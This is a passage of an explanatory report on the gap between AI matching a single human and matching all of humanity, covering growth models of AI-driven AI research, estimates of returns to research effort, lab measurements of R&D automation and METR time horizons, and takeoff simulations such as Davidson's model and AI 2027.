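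Physical production is the hardest part to accelerate, but it has an advantage under Trammell's distinction between goods and ideas, because a second robot factory is as useful as the first. If robots can build and run factories that make more robots, along with the chips and power stations they need, industrial output can grow by copying, much as software does, only more slowly. If the all-humanity level is measured by economic output, the date AI reaches it depends mainly on how fast this copying happens. Suppose AI-run industry begins at 1% of today's world output. If it doubles every year, it matches today's total in less than seven years, but if each doubling takes five years, it needs about 33. Nobody has yet observed a fully automated industry that reproduces itself, so no doubling time has been measured.

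## Growth models of AI research that improves AI

The arithmetic on computing power is based on effective compute growing at about its recent pace. That growth could speed up if AI takes over the research that improves AI, because each improvement would add to the research effort behind the next. This feedback is the second main argument for a short gap between AI matching any single human and AI matching all of humanity.

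In 1965, I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one that surpasses any person at all intellectual activities, could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good's argument implicitly repeats the design step, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on.

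Good did not say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and his conclusion depends on both. If each machine adds half as much ability as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain. But if each improvement takes less time than the last and is just as large, progress can become extremely fast. In a 1985 model that Ord describes, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who design faster computers and run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and an endless series of doublings fits into four years.

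### The standard model

Recent work mostly borrows its equations from the economics of growth. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, A stands for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which software quality rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

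The number λ (lambda) measures returns to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is lower, and at 0.5 it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace. The number β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles.

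Keeping the growth rate steady while A doubles therefore requires 2^(β/λ) times as many researchers, or four times as many if λ is 0.5 and β is 1. Human organisations can do this only while they can keep hiring.

Full automation changes where the researchers come from. If better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, then E = kA, where k is a constant, and every doubling of A also doubles the workforce. Substituting this into the equation gives

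growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is another constant. Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. At r = 2, a doubling of A requires only 1.4 times as many researchers to hold the pace, and the developer gets twice as many. At r = 0.5, holding the pace requires four times as many, so progress slows down.

The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is reasonable when the improvement makes the same AI cheaper to run, but less secure when it makes the AI more capable. In the second case, Chan and colleagues treat a given gain in capability as an equal gain in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

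### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of published estimates for three areas of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. The next doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and so on. The first nine doublings take about 17 months in total, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

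The λ of 1.40 in this example is unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas economists who use this model normally assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers tend to get in one another's way. Keeping the same r with λ at 1 would lower β to 0.72, and reaching the tenfold pace would then take about 23 months. On the other hand, the example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when a company goes from thousands of human researchers to the equivalent of millions.

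The outcome depends heavily on r. The illustrative figures in the table below use the same equation and assume that β is 1, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the number of chips is fixed. The last column shows how long AI labour takes to grow 800-fold, from 10 million human-equivalents to 8 billion.

| Returns to research effort (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time to a tenfold pace | Time to 800 times as much labour |
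|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | never | 25 years |
| 0.8 | 115% | never | 7.1 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | never | 3.6 years |
| 1.2 | 87% | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.4 | 76% | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 54% | 9 months | 10 months |

The same equation can therefore produce a gap of less than a year or one of decades. The longest gaps are somewhat artificial, though, because companies would presumably keep buying chips. If hardware and investment follow the trends in the argument on computing power (1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 times a year), chips alone would provide 800 times as much labour in about five years. For the gap to last decades when measured by labour count, returns to research would have to be low and investment would have to slow sharply.

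When r is above 1, the equation gives infinite software quality at a finite date. With the inputs of Chan and colleagues, that date is 19 months after the start, less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues point out that infinite labour would not produce infinite progress, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They expect r to fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes in the infinity. He compares the equation to exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process well even though something always stops it later.

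In a famous example from demography, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population in 1960. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. It had matched centuries of data, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of the 1960 paper.

### Where the estimates of r come from

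Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software quality has doubled more often than research effort, r is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error). They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field, and took progress from earlier estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient.

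Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values at which progress fades. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also lists other researchers' estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

Ho and Whitfill are sceptical of their own numbers. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Economists also designed the equation for whole economies, whose inputs and output grow by a few per cent a year. But in an intelligence explosion, the inputs would grow by orders of magnitude within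 a few years.

Chan and colleagues add that estimates of r may be too high because computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some ideas help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore come from greater computing power. Most estimates also cover only the first stage of training and omit later refinements and better software for using tools, which may make them too low.

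Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Each year, spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, based on its likely share of research spending. These inputs give an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold.

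They then correct their estimates for a fixed supply of chips, which matters more than the choice of data. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips for their experiments does not. If two-thirds of the return to research comes from computing, only a third comes from labour. Dividing their central estimates by three puts all of them below 1. In the table above, that lengthens the gap from one or two years to many years unless companies add chips.

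### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Whether to divide by three depends on how far good judgement can make up for a lack of computing. More researchers could design experiments more carefully or test an idea on a small model first, but eventually someone may have to try it at full size. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, labour can replace computing well enough that the condition for an explosion is r > 1, while below 1 the fixed stock of chips sets a ceiling on research effort. Dividing by three applies to the borderline case, σ = 1.

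Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to AI staff wages. If it is easy to replace people with computing, companies should have responded by buying much more computing per employee. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

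When computing is measured by raw power, σ is estimated at 2.58, which means that labour and computing replace each other easily. But experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's estimate falls to −0.10 when they instead count how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became so much easier to find as software improved that a constant human staff could cause one too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

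The near-frontier result relies on very weak data. For the split of computing between research and training, Whitfill and Wu had only OpenAI's 2024 ratio of one to three, which they applied to all four companies in every year. In effect they assumed that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The raw-computing result has somewhat better data but ignores the size of models. I would not call either number a measurement of how an automated laboratory would behave.

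Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments of the present size on the same chips. But if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the larger experiments would use up the compute saved, and the number of experiments would stay the same. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because small experiments can mislead but researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones.

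Even if limited computing power caps the speed-up, the cap can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a common setting of the equation, equivalent to σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. That rules out an endless explosion but still allows the threefold speed-up in the worked example. A limit on computing therefore affects the gap only if it takes hold early.

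### Data and tasks that resist automation

AI developers have relied on text from the internet and on demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers reduce their reliance on both sources by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers were right. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI can change a training program and see whether the result improves. It suits biology less because the feedback is slow, noisy and expensive. Progress could therefore become very fast in AI research while remaining slower in other sciences.

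Tasks that AI cannot do are a separate obstacle, since the standard model assumes full automation from the start. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, and a second loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough, but that condition is demanding, and Chan and colleagues treat the finding as showing only what is possible in principle.

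*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tests a version of that condition against data. In its model, an intelligence explosion requires rising efficiency, so that the same chips supply more AI labour, and rising capability, so that fewer tasks are left for people. Rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. The tasks left for people hold up the work if only efficiency improves, while a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

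The paper measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. On the software and research tasks in its data, AI takes over about 60% of the work still left to people each time the horizon doubles. Excluding the share of this progress that came from bigger computers, the return on capability is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. The return on efficiency is only 1.07. AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold.

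The paper then draws each input at random from its plausible range, 200,000 times. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the draws. The paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it partly reflects the ranges chosen. The more useful result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out computing for experiments, so it cannot settle the question that Whitfill and Wu raise.

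### The time each round takes

In the standard equation, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, improvements take time to reach the next system, and Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, however short, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

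Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink quickly enough for an endless number of them to fit into that time. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on add up to two years, but with rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the rounds also shrink towards zero. Li and colleagues likewise find that any fixed delay before an improvement comes into use prevents infinite growth in their model.

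The delay matters well before the curve reaches infinity. In the worked example, the last four doublings together take a little over three months, about as long as one large training run today. To keep up that pace, a developer would have to make software 16 times better in a single run, shorten the runs, or find most of the improvements outside them. More efficient training does shorten runs. Ord notes that a loop can take decades, for a new generation of chip-making machines, or seconds, for rewriting the software around a model. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

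Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much a delay limits the feedback. In his model, each improvement leads to further improvements one development cycle later, and a number similar to r measures how much of the gain carries over. If that number is 1.4 and a cycle takes six months, a small extra gain takes about a year to double, even with unlimited research effort. Adding researchers speeds up progress within a cycle but can't make the feedback any faster than this.

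In the trajectory Ord considers most plausible, progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It accelerates as AI takes over the research and rounds of improvement get shorter, then becomes exponential again at a much faster rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally, it levels off as improvements run out. This trajectory is less dramatic than the one the standard equation gives, but it is compatible with a short gap. Ord points out that running today's progress ten times as fast would deliver a decade of it every year.

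### Random timing and uncertain dates

The standard equation treats progress as smooth, but discoveries come at irregular times. Li and colleagues instead model separate ideas that arrive at random, more often as software improves. The condition for an explosion is still r > 1, but the model gives a range of possible dates instead of one. Even with every parameter known, the uncertainty does not shrink relative to the time remaining. A forecast that could easily be off by 30% of the remaining time with a year to go could just as easily be off by 30% with a month to go.

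Nobody knows the parameters, which is a particular problem if r could be just above 1. Halving the difference between λ and β doubles the wait, so a forecaster who cannot rule out a tiny difference has to allow for extremely long waits. In the model of Li and colleagues, the average wait is then infinite, even for someone certain that the explosion will come. This is a good reason to give medians rather than averages when forecasting the gap.

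Acceleration would also be hard to recognise early. Li and colleagues derive how many ideas an observer must see to distinguish an accelerating process from a steady one. Their formula assumes an ideal observer who sees every idea and knows the initial rate. With the inputs from Chan and colleagues, and if each idea improves software by 1%, this observer would need about 130 ideas for an error rate of 5%. That is six to seven months of progress, more than a third of the time to the explosion. Chan and colleagues think that AI does not yet contribute enough to research for acceleration to sustain itself, though newer systems are probably getting close.

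### How long could acceleration last?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the assumption that growth will keep accelerating. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks slow complex processes and that physical limits eventually constrain growth. He thinks that anyone who expects growth to keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude therefore needs strong evidence, and that the best-known philosophical defences do not supply it.

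This is a strong objection to Good's "unquestionably". It is a weaker objection to a short gap by labour count, which requires much less growth. Going from 10 million human-equivalents to 8 billion takes just under three orders of magnitude. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI research is fully automated, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. Those limits are largely guesswork, but even the lower one is twice as many orders of magnitude as the labour count requires. Thorstad's point about ideas getting harder to find could still matter well before those limits are reached, because it could mean a low value of r.

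### From better software to all of humanity

In most of these models, A measures efficiency, so the explosion is in the amount of AI labour. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and notes that no one has yet modelled a real intelligence explosion. He regards the labour version as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also choose to make their successors smarter.

The models therefore fit the labour count best and are much less informative about when AI could outperform the best possible team of humans. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world, and nobody knows whether an AI twice as intelligent is worth two researchers or a thousand. Burtsev puts AGI and ASI on a single scale of capability, at 50% and 80% of the way to the limit of the current research approach, but he chose both positions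 for illustration, and the time between them depends on that choice.

Faster AI research may also leave some skills unimproved. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current methods succeed at tasks where there is no clear way to score the result. But AI research may be among the first jobs that AI can do completely, in which case much of the acceleration would happen before AI reached the single-human level. Both milestones would then come sooner, and software would already be improving very fast when AI reached the first.

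If the all-humanity level means matching the world's economic output, reaching it takes more than better software. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing economic models of full automation, find that machines that can produce more machines would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not be enough to cause it. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* separates the feedback loop in algorithms, which might finish in a few months, from wider loops that may take five to twenty years.

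## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

The growth models can give a gap of one year or several decades, depending on how strongly better AI speeds up the research behind the next AI. For this feedback to happen, AI has to take over part of an AI company's work, the company has to get more research done as a result, and the extra research has to produce better AI sooner. Companies publish a good deal about how much work AI does, less about how much it speeds up their research, and hardly anything about how much of their models' improvement is due to AI.

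### How much of the work AI does

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code. The figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It may be slightly too low, because the records have gaps and people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Tom's Hardware.

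In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which covers research work that lines of code can miss, such as deciding which experiment to run, which may take no code. The index rates research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, described in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

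According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Work records may show who did a task, but they provide much less information about how important it was.

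If the 26% figure is right, and AI did that part of the work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if people spend the time they save checking what AI did.

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people still setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that were four to eight hours long. The argument from computing power counts human-equivalents as workers who do not need this help, but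 a company with millions of such interns would soon run out of people to supervise them.

### How well AI does research

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, speeding up code that trains a small AI model without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results don't mean real training runs could become 52 times as fast.

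In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor did without any new method, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

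Anthropic also tested research judgement by taking 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asking various models for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model from November 2025. This selection of moments favours the models, because the researchers' choices left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

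Outside the company, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question themselves may judge other answers harshly. Still, Anthropic also finds that Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment as well as skilled people but is much weaker at choosing goals. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

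People disagree about how much this weakness in judgement matters. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal even with mediocre judgement. The opposite view is that choosing the right problem is the scarce skill, and that faster execution mostly produces more unnecessary experiments. Anthropic's staff already have more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue, which suggests that choosing between them is at least becoming a larger part of the job.

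### Whether the research goes faster

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a 2025 METR study, experienced programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed, and it had in fact slowed them down. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

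Some of the additional output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not shorten the development of the next model by four years.

Anthropic as a whole has sped up much less than its employees' answers suggest. Its Risk Report of August 2026 describes the company's research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace in the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5.

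The survey and these findings can both be roughly right. Ho and Whitfill gave labour a third of the weight in AI research and computing the other two-thirds. With those weights, quadrupling labour without adding computing multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Code review also slows work at Anthropic, because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that when Anthropic judged in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR later had much better access to the evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,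 saying that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's own chart of results on real research tasks looks flat. That is a reason for caution about the milestone announcement, but the chart covers only one set of tasks and cannot rule out faster progress on others.

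### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures what AI can do rather than how much a company uses it. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a range of software and research tasks, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, if a system succeeds at 90% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, half of those that take two hours and 10% of those that take 16 hours, its time horizon is two hours, even if it finishes the two-hour tasks in ten minutes. On the same curve, its horizon at 80% reliability is only about half an hour.

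The horizon grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. That is a 180-fold increase, or one doubling every 3.2 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about six and a half months since 2019. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, but at the recent rates growth offsets a 20% reduction in little more than a month.

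Time horizons have since become harder to measure. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and considers anything above that unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which a system's success rate falls to half, so estimating it requires enough tasks that the system fails. If the system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. Longer tasks are expensive to add because skilled people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes a human.

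If the trend continued from 16 hours, the horizon would need seven doublings to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. That would take a little over two years if it doubled every four months, and about four years if it doubled every seven months. The AI Futures Project also uses the time horizon to date the milestones in its simulations. But a one-year horizon on METR's tasks would still fall short of the single-human level, because the tasks come from software and research, and a system that fails half of them would be a poor substitute for most employees. The horizon also does not directly indicate when AI could match all of humanity.

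A shorter doubling time would be expected if AI were speeding up AI research, but companies were also spending more on computing, buying more data and hiring more researchers. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's essay doesn't separate these causes. The time horizon alone also doesn't show whether a system is improving itself or speeding up coding under human direction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Anthropic had shown only the second.

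### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no staff or computing. Their condition is

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

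Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research is r in the growth models. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so r is 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, tripling training compute adds about 7 points, so one point corresponds to roughly 15% more effective compute. If r is 1, research effort has to grow by the same percentage as algorithmic efficiency to sustain the pace of progress. Progress therefore accelerates on its own only if each additional point of capability raises research effort by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research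 at least 15% more productive.

To see whether AI has been that useful, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggests, their productivity has risen by an average of 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). It would have had to rise roughly tenfold in total to reach the threshold.

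Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that people are only one input to research, so research effort rises by less than people's productivity. A factor of 2, which Anthropic says its research has not reached, gives about 4% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times. If research effort still triples each year, one estimate for the largest models, 2.5 times a year, gives an r of 0.83 and a threshold of about 18%. A rate of 10 gives an r of 2.1 and a threshold of about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and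 raise the threshold.

An average since early 2025 can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain. The recent return would then be 19% per point, above the threshold. If the total gain was only twofold, the recent return would be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the return has been rising, because early language models were almost useless to researchers and current ones are clearly useful. So their calculation is better evidence that the feedback was too weak on average over this period than that it is too weak now.

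Better data could narrow this down, especially data on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run for the same work. That rate is the biggest unknown in the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Knowing it alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Code shares, the automation index and time horizons, the kind of data companies publish, concern what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies for their rate of algorithmic progress and for how they divide research spending. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

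Even if the feedback passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until that part has little room left for improvement. For instance, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, optimization can at most double its speed. The acceleration might also be limited to skills that are easy to score, in which case AI could still take a long time to reach the single-human level.

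## Simulations that put dates on the milestones

Growth models estimate how fast AI would improve once it had taken over AI research, but not when that would happen. To get dates, some forecasters have built simulations that follow AI development from the present through a series of milestones. The main inputs are computing power, the share of work AI can do, how much this speeds up research, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

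Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so the modellers give each one a range. The program draws one value from every range, calculates the progress that follows and records the date of each milestone. It repeats this with new values, usually thousands of times. If AI can do all coding work before 2030 in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, the forecast is a 30% chance that AI will reach that milestone before 2030. Statisticians call this method Monte Carlo simulation.

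Each simulation run gives a date for every milestone, so the modellers can measure the gap between milestones within each run instead of subtracting one median from another. But adding runs does not add evidence, because the spread of dates depends on the input ranges the modellers chose, and many of those are educated guesses.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured takeoff as the time from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. In his model, AI can do more tasks as the effective compute used to train it rises. When AI takes over research tasks, software improves faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more tasks.

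Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. At tenfold growth a year, the rate in the argument from computing power, that would take four years, but his median estimate was about three.

Takeoff lasts longer if it is measured from the point when AI can do 20% of AI research rather than 20% of all work, because AI will probably reach that point first. For example, if it takes a tenth as much effective compute to get there, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff starts about a year earlier.

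Davidson's three years, however, lead up to the first milestone and don't measure the gap between the two, because AI that can do every cognitive task has already reached the single-human level, apart from physical work. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out in *Takeoff Forecast* that he did not design his main model to predict what happens afterwards. In a separate section, Davidson gave a 65% chance of an explosion driven by software alone, which would typically multiply effective compute by 100 to 1,000. He later gave a 50% chance that three years of normal progress would fit into one year.

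With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Davidson also lowered his estimate of r, the returns to research effort, from 2 to 1.2. The first milestone therefore looks closer than it did in 2023, but the acceleration after it looks weaker.

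### The takeoff forecast of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its research and develops superintelligence within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story with others, argued for this pace in *Takeoff Forecast*. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that this forecast helped the team space out the milestones but otherwise mainly explained their reasoning.

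The forecast has four milestones. A superhuman coder matches the company's best programmer at the coding involved in AI research. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. At both milestones, the company can run 30 times as many AI workers as it has human researchers, each 30 times as fast as the best person. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the company's median researcher. ASI has a similar lead over the best professional at every cognitive task.

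For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need with no help from AI and no growth in computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone.

| Milestone | Median date | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up of software research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5× |
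| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250× |
| ASI | April 2028 | | 2,000× |

The first step is four years of human work. It would take 0.8 years at a constant fivefold speed-up and about two months at a constant 25-fold one. The simulation raises the speed-up gradually from 5 to 25. If it rises by the same percentage with each equal share of the work, then

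time = (human-only years / first speed-up) × (1 − first / last) / ln(last / first)

With the forecast's numbers, this is (4 / 5) × (1 − 5 / 25) / ln(5), or 0.40 years, just under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, partly because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. By the same formula, the second step's 19 years of human research take 0.30 years and the third step's 95 years take 0.16, both matching the simulation's medians. The formula therefore has AI doing all three steps, 118 years' worth of human research, in about ten months.

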